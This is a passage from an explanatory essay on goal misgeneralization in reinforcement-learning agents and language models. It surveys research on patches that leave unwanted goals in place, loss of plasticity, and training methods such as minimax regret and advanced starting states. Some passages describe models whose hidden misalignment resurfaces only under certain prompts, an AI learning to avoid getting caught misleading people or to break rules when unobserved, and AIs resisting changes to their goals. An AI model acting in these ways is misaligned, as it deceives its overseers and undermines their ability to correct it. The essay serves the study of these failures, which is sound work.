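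Developers who want to replace an early goal should therefore train the agent on tasks where that goal conflicts with the new one. More practice at tasks that an agent with either goal would complete may only strengthen the early goal. For example, if the CoinRun agent had gone on to train on thousands of new levels with the coin always at the far right, its preference for going right would probably have grown even stronger, just as the maze agent's preference for red did.

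### Patches that leave a tendency in place

Developers usually train against the bad behaviour they have seen, which may be only one result of an unwanted goal. According to Arbital, such a patch may have "only blocked one expression of that tendency". Similar behaviour can return in another form once the AI has more options. The ban on tickling in Arbital's story about smiles is an example of such a patch.

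A recent experiment with language models supports part of this warning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) started with models trained to write code with hidden security flaws. Earlier research had shown that this training makes a model behave badly in many other ways, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.

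After the full 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions such as how to make money quickly. When instructed to write its answers as Python code, which resembled its earlier training, it gave harmful answers about ten times as often, but still only 0.41% of the time. The later training had removed nearly all of the bad behaviour, including most of what the coding instructions could bring out.

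The result was much worse when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of example. With 20% flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were harmful, compared with 22.3% under the coding instructions. Someone who tested only ordinary questions would have thought the model was safe.

These models returned to bad behaviour in situations that resembled their earlier training, whereas the problem Arbital describes arises in new situations. GPT-4o also did not become more capable between the patch and the test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a patch can be incomplete, but weaker evidence that making a model more capable will expose what the patch missed.

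Later training can also weaken a value that developers wanted to keep. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 3,000 texts about compassion for animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of helpful answers and another on 5,000 programming examples. On a test of concern for animals, the starting model scored 60.2%. The copy trained on helpful answers scored 35.7%, while the copy trained on programming scored 65.2%, which was not a significant change.

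Neither set of examples was meant to oppose compassion. Seawell and colleagues suggest that related subjects compete for the same parts of a network, and that programming has too little in common with ethics to interfere. If so, developers can't assume a value is safe just because later training never penalizes it. But the main comparison used only 30 questions and one small model, and a second language model marked the answers.

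How much later training erases also depends on the kind of training. Shenfeld and colleagues taught models mathematics, science and the use of tools, and found that reinforcement learning left their older abilities almost unchanged. Training on fixed examples reached similar results on the new tasks but erased much more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) traces this advantage of reinforcement learning mainly to on-policy data. Both studies compared abilities, and the same may not hold for values. Seawell and colleagues found that reinforcement learning damaged compassion more than training on examples did, with less than a third as much data.

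Replay, which mixes old experience into new training, can protect what a network has learned. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tested replay in a simulation where learners could follow a rule of conduct or break it to get on with a task. Some learned the rule first and then entered a sandbox that favoured the task. Without replay, a network that had almost always followed the rule soon broke it almost every time. With full replay, it broke the rule at most once in 10,000 choices.

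But when the sandbox came first, replay preserved the bad habit instead. Networks with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of later training in the social setting. Replay preserves whatever behaviour the network learned first, so it helps only if developers know that behaviour is worth keeping.

### Networks that become worse at learning

Even feedback that directly targets the old goal may have little effect if the network has become bad at learning, a problem called loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

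In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% of the test pictures right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did only about as well as a linear network, one of the simplest kinds, and some did worse.

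The researchers also trained a simulated ant to walk using PPO, the algorithm Brown and Young used. The ant improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed even though its surroundings hadn't changed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. Most of the units in its network had become inactive.

Brown and Young consider their findings consistent with research on loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn. But their agents trained for at most 6 million steps, and most of them learned their second goals quickly, so an inability to learn does not by itself explain why the old preferences lasted. Loss of plasticity would be an additional problem for an AI that trained for much longer.

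Size delays the problem in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, over and over, and tested at intervals how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. (Millidge is the researcher who argues that values carry further than ability.) Every model eventually became slower to learn. From this they estimated how many blocks of training, T, a model with P parameters can go through before the decline begins:

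T = 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × P<sup>0.8269</sup>

Each block was 5 billion tokens long. A model with a billion parameters should begin to decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and doubling its size should delay the decline by about 77%. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest model trained had 314 million parameters. The decline was gradual and fairly small, unlike the collapse of the ant. Smaller models showed a similar decline when they trained on all eight languages at once.

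How suddenly the training changes may matter more than how long it lasts. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network to memorize random labels for pictures of digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. When the labels changed all at once, the network's accuracy fell from perfect to chance within 50 sets of labels. When each change was spread over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed close to perfect.

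This is encouraging for Christiano, who expects AI to improve in small steps. But Liu and Mou controlled how fast the task changed, which developers can't always do. The woodcutting agent improved gradually and still went abruptly from a forest to bare ground.

Researchers have also found ways to keep a network able to learn. Dohare and colleagues regularly replaced a few little-used units with fresh random ones and slightly penalized large weights, which largely prevented the ant's decline. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore some of a network's early capacity to learn. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), copies of a model later learned faster if their earlier rewards had depended on their answers. These methods should make a bad goal easier to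 correct, but later training might also remove a good one more easily.

### When to stop updating an AI's goals

Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that correcting an AI's goals too much or too little can be dangerous. He considers an AI with two learning processes, which he thinks people also have. One updates its beliefs from what it observes, and the other updates its desires from a reward. If someone tells you that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, your beliefs change but your desires don't. If you try a new hobby and enjoy it, you will want to do it again.

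The longer the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires match the reward, including any mistakes in it. For example, if the reward depends on people's feedback, the AI may come to want to force people to give good feedback. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Under-sculpting means stopping too soon, which leaves the AI with whatever it happened to want at the time. In these terms, goal misgeneralization results when an AI's desires fail to update, and specification gaming results when they update for the worse.

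Which danger is greater depends on whether the reward is correct in the newly reached states. CoinRun and Tree Gridworld had correct rewards, so further updates in the new situations could only help. The AI in Arbital's story was rewarded for smiles, so more training would have made it pursue smiles even more. A real reward might be correct in everyday situations but wrong in unusual ones, and developers would then want only some of the updates.

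Developers could stop updating the AI after a certain time, hoping that it learns the intended goal first and the mistakes later. But Byrnes expects an AI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people react at once when they notice that someone has misled them. The AI would then have the wrong goal from the start.

Byrnes finds a better model in human compassion. People learn it from others who are physically present, but they don't unlearn it when those people are absent and can't react. He suggests that the brain pauses this kind of learning unless somebody is there. An AI with no such pause might break a rule unnoticed, benefit from it, and gradually learn that breaking rules is fine if nobody sees.

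An AI may also have preferences about how its own goals change. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to start wanting cigarettes, and an AI could have similar reasons to avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Avoiding them would protect a good goal as well as a bad one. Seawell and colleagues note that a model may also comply with its training to keep its present values. Byrnes expects most advanced AIs to resist changes to their goals, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their desires as they age.

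Suppose developers managed to give an AI a good goal, such as human flourishing, and fixed it in place. The AI would still have to decide what counts as flourishing after new technology had changed the world. Byrnes points out that people considering such a question keep consulting their own moral feelings, which an AI might not have. One commenter replied that much of human morality comes from culture and reasoning, and that Claude models can already think sensibly about fairly unfamiliar cases. Byrnes is less impressed by such answers, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He expects an AI to face situations as new to it as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

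## Whether training can include situations the agent cannot yet reach

Developers would have less need to undo an early goal if they could include states that distinguish between goals in training before the agent could reach them by itself. Langosco and colleagues did this on a small scale by moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's levels, and longer episodes introduced such states in Monster Gridworld. In both cases, the researchers already knew which situations to add.

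### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

A program can also search for such situations. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using a program that looks for levels where the agent has high regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the total discounted reward a policy can expect in that level, and π′ ranges over all possible policies.

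For example, the mouse in their corner maze earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. Suppose it has learned to run to the top left corner and stay there. Its regret is zero in levels where the cheese is in that corner. If the cheese is somewhere else, 20 steps away, the best policy earns about 0.98 with their discount factor of 0.999, while the mouse earns nothing, so its regret is about 0.98. If one level in 10,000 is like this, the mouse loses about 0.0001 points per level on average, and training may never correct it. But if a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing high-regret levels until half of them are like this, the average loss rises to 0.49. Once the mouse learns to go to the cheese, its regret in these levels falls and the adversary moves on to others.

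Training of this kind aims for minimax regret, which means making the agent's regret as small as possible on the mix of levels that is worst for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about it. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training finds a policy within a small distance ε of the best. If distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, a policy that follows the rival goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Ordinary training can therefore settle on the rival goal whenever α is at most ε.

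Under the second theorem, a policy within ε of minimax regret also comes within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the levels, including whatever mix it meets after training. An ideal policy that can see which level it is in has no regret on any of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any practical method will find such a policy.

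### Results in three mazes

The researchers tested this in three environments. The first was the maze with cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the mouse could learn to look for the dish. The third was a version of Langosco and colleagues' maze with keys and chests. It usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, but the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and did comparison runs at zero and 100%.

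When levels were drawn at random, the mice pursued the rival goal unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in the first and third environments, or about 1% in the second. More training helped only a little. In the dish environment, when distinguishing levels were rarest, 1.5 billion steps on random levels helped less than 200 million steps with most of the adversaries.

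One adversary stored high-regret levels and replayed them. Another also edited the stored levels, for example by adding or removing a wall. The editing adversary worked in all three environments at every share above zero, provided that it had the exact regret. The exact regret came from a program that solved each maze, and developers will rarely have such a program for more complicated tasks.

The researchers therefore also estimated regret as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level minus its current average there. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than random levels in the keys and chests environment. The estimate was misleading because the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests.

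This weakness matters most for states beyond the agent's ability. If an agent has never earned any reward in a level, its best score and its current score are both zero, and so is its estimated regret. The adversary then gains no more by choosing that level than by choosing one the agent has mastered. Detecting that a weak agent could score higher requires a better player's score for comparison. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a separately trained policy could provide one.

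An adversary that looked only for low rewards would not solve this. When the researchers tried one in the corner maze, usually about 80% of the levels it stored were mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the mice failed to learn even the ordinary levels. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy could do better there.

When training started with no distinguishing levels, the editing adversary failed if its edits always left the cheese in the corner and succeeded if they could put it anywhere. The researchers had to write an edit that moved the cheese, but they didn't have to tell the adversary that "go to the corner" was a rival goal. In another test, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only in a region around the corner. Some adversaries still produced mice that did well with cheese anywhere in the maze, so the added states do not always have to include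 every case that will matter later.

### Lending a weak agent extra powers

*Inner Alignment via Superpowers*, a forum post from a 2022 research training programme, proposes changing the agent instead of the level. During parts of its training, a weak agent in a grid world would get extra actions, such as moving the coin, teleporting or walking through walls. Its designers would also encourage it to try things it was unsure would earn a reward. An agent that had only ever collected yellow coins might create a yellow line and get nothing, then create a red coin and get a point, and so learn that the reward depends on shape and not colour.

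The aim is to simulate an increase in the agent's ability before it happens. In Tree Gridworld, for example, an unskilled agent that could sometimes chop down trees from a distance might clear the whole grid in just over ten steps. It would then experience a grid without trees long before it could clear one with its ordinary skill.

The post outlines an experiment but reports no results, and commenters raised several problems. One pointed out that an agent able to teleport to the coin would just do that, end the episode and never learn to play. A defender of the idea replied that the agent should have such powers only some of the time, so that it also had to learn to manage without them.

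Another commenter worried that the agent might learn a rule about the powers themselves, such as always or never using them, rather than which outcomes to seek. It might also behave well when it had the powers and badly when it didn't. The defender hoped that a single rule covering both cases would be simpler, so the agent would be more likely to learn it. The commenter thought the rule about powers might often be simpler. Which rule the agent would learn seems to me the crucial uncertainty, because an agent that treats power it was given as a special case may have learned nothing about how to use power it gains through its own skill.

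The post includes a more ambitious version for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Such an agent would change its model's current state to represent the world it most wanted, and its designers would reward it for how closely that matched the world they wanted. This would let the agent get feedback on outcomes it could not bring about. A commenter asked how this could work with MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model, since nobody knows which of the model's numbers represent the coin's position. The defender answered that the extra actions could push the model's state in random directions, and the agent would learn to use these actions by seeing what they did. The designers would still need a reward function that scored any state of the model correctly, and random pushes might produce states that correspond to nothing in the real world.

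Designers can also grant only the powers they know how to program, and they need a safe place to grant them. One commenter suggested deliberately building a weak robot and occasionally giving it full strength on an obstacle course. The reply was that a harmless robot could train at full strength anyway, and nobody would want to try this with a superhuman one.

### Extra states with inaccurate values

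An agent can also collect more varied experience by exploring. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can help even if the extra states are useless for the task. In the simplest example, an agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to reach the centre. There are four training versions, each with its own starting arm and background colour, so the agent can learn which way to move from the colour alone. An agent trained in the usual way solved all four versions but failed when the background was white. If an agent also trains on the other arms in each version, it sees every colour with every correct move, and colour stops being a useful guide. Agents trained this way did much better on the white background.

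However, training on extra states can make an agent's value estimates less accurate. Many learning programs estimate a state's value partly from their estimate for the next state. If an agent enters a state through a random move and never finds out where its own policy would lead from there, its estimate for that state may be little better than a guess, and the error spreads to its estimate for the previous state. In a grid of four connected rooms, adding some random moves to the training data slightly improved the agent's performance in new layouts but increased the average error in its value estimates.

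Weltevrede and colleagues' remedy, Explore-Go, has the agent explore for a random number of steps, then treats the state it reaches as the start of the episode. The agent learns only from what happens next, so it finds out what its own policy achieves from that state. After training on 200 layouts, this improved results on 200 unfamiliar ones with two learning algorithms. A method that explored throughout training tried more of the possible states and actions, but its value estimates were less accurate and it generalized less well. The researchers say these results do not fully isolate the trade-off between variety and accuracy. Most of their tasks involved reaching a particular place.

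An inaccurate value in a distinguishing state could be worse than none, since it might teach the agent that the intended choice is the bad one. Exploration is also limited by the explorer's skill. In the example of the state behind 20 steps, an explorer that passes each step half the time would arrive only about once in a million attempts. Explore-Go is better suited to states that a skilled agent has stopped visiting, like the "wrong" path in the T-shaped maze, than to states the agent has not reached yet.

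### Starting partway through

If designers can place an agent partway along the 20 steps, the arithmetic changes completely. With a 0.5 chance of passing each step, the results are:

| Steps left at the start | Chance of arriving in an episode | Expected arrivals in 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 0.1 |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 98 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3,125 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 50,000 |
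| 0 | certain | 100,000 |

The states can come from a recording of somebody doing the task. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) describes an agent that learned a difficult Atari game by starting near the end of a recorded game, and then from gradually earlier points. The recording helped only if the starting point moved back gradually, and on difficult games the pace had to depend on the agent's progress instead of a fixed schedule.

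*DiscoDemo* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated robots, using 20 demonstrations. The starting point moves earlier once the robot has succeeded in nine of its last ten attempts from there. An agent with a 0.5 chance of passing each step would therefore keep starting at the last step until it improved. As its starting point then moved earlier, it would still pass through the later states, including any distinguishing state near the end.

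Training can start a language model from a partly finished piece of work. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a program replays the first part of a coding agent's earlier attempt to restore the code, the conversation and the tool results. The current model continues from there and is trained only on what it writes. That data is on-policy, even if the model could not have reached the starting point unaided.

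What a model learns this way can also help it when it starts the task from the beginning. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reports that training on partly solved problems made a model better at solving the same problems without help, although it did not learn to copy the part it had been given. In *MOER* (2026), a model was more accurate when it continued from an expert's opening, but its accuracy without one gradually caught up, partly because the openings got shorter. These experiments measured skill at solving problems, so they don't show that a goal learned this way would also persist when the model starts from the beginning. But they make it somewhat less likely that help during training leaves a model dependent on it, which is the main worry about superpowers.

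A demonstration can supply only states that somebody has already reached. It also has to contain a case where the goals conflict.

### Describing a situation in words

With a language model, designers can describe a situation nobody has ever been in, instead of simulating it. They might tell the model that it has just gained control of a company's bank accounts, ask what it would do, and rate the answer. The training on advice in *Teaching Claude Why* is evidence that judgements about described dilemmas can affect what a model does, but the evidence covers only situations the model could already reach. A description also leaves out most of a real situation, and the model might not act as it said it would if it really controlled the accounts.

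The ratings are a further difficulty. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained on an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Suppose the engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss subtler mistakes. Training might teach the model either to report whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, because both would get a perfect score.

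Adding the subtle examples to training would not help if the engineer mislabelled them. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, every fully capable agent will end up predicting the engineer's labels. Without those examples, the agent might still learn the intended goal, but training on these mistakes rules that out. The theorem applies to an ideal agent that earns the best possible score in every situation, so a real model might not copy every mistake.

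### What each method depends on

The methods differ in which obstacle they can remove: a lack of skill, a lack of tools or permission, or an inability to represent the difference between two goals.

| Method | Lack of skill | Lack of tools or permission | Inability to represent the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret training | Yes, if a program can build the state and estimate regret there | Only if the levels include them | No |
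| Superpowers | Yes | Yes, in a simulation | No |
| Extra exploration | Only as far as the explorer can get | No | Sometimes, by breaking up misleading patterns |
| Advanced starting states | Yes | Yes, if designers can build the state | No |
| Demonstrations | Yes, if somebody has got there | Only if the demonstrator had them | No |
| Hypothetical cases | Yes | Yes | Only if the model can understand the explanation |

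All of them need a person or program to generate the distinguishing state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train an agent in such levels once they have found them. They hope the search will improve as AI does, because a more capable system should also make a better adversary. This is a good reason to expect the search to keep up in games and software, where a program can build almost any situation. It is less reassuring for real opportunities to seize power, because developers can only imitate them and a capable AI might be able to tell the difference.

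The reward in the new state must also be right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this too, but acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in unusual cases. An adversary could make such a mistake much worse. In Arbital's story about smiles, an AI that refused to give people heroin would have enormous regret by the measure its programmers had chosen, so the adversary would fill its training with opportunities to hand out heroin until it stopped refusing.

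An agent with low regret can still do harm, even if the reward is right. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that comparing an agent with the best possible policy cannot separate a disappointing result from a disaster. Suppose the best policy is worth 100 points and an agent achieves 99. If the world without the agent would be worth 90, the agent has done a lot of good, but if it would be worth 99.5, people would have been better off without the agent. The paper proposes measuring harm relative to the world without the agent, on a scale that runs down to the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want.

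Finally, the agent must be able to represent the difference between situations. Suppose two levels look identical to the agent but require opposite choices, and the correct choice is worth 1 point in each. Across an even mix of the two, the agent can average at most half a point, so its regret can't average below 0.5. The basic minimax rule then gives it no incentive to reduce its regret below 0.5 in any other level, even one it could solve perfectly. A refinement of the rule can restore that incentive, but it can't teach the agent to tell the two levels apart.

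An agent may also be unable to represent a difference until later in its training. The boy who picked a toy lorry for his grandmother would not have learned more from extra birthdays at that age. Early visits to a distinguishing state may likewise teach an agent nothing about the distinction, so designers need to keep supplying that state as the agent's understanding grows.
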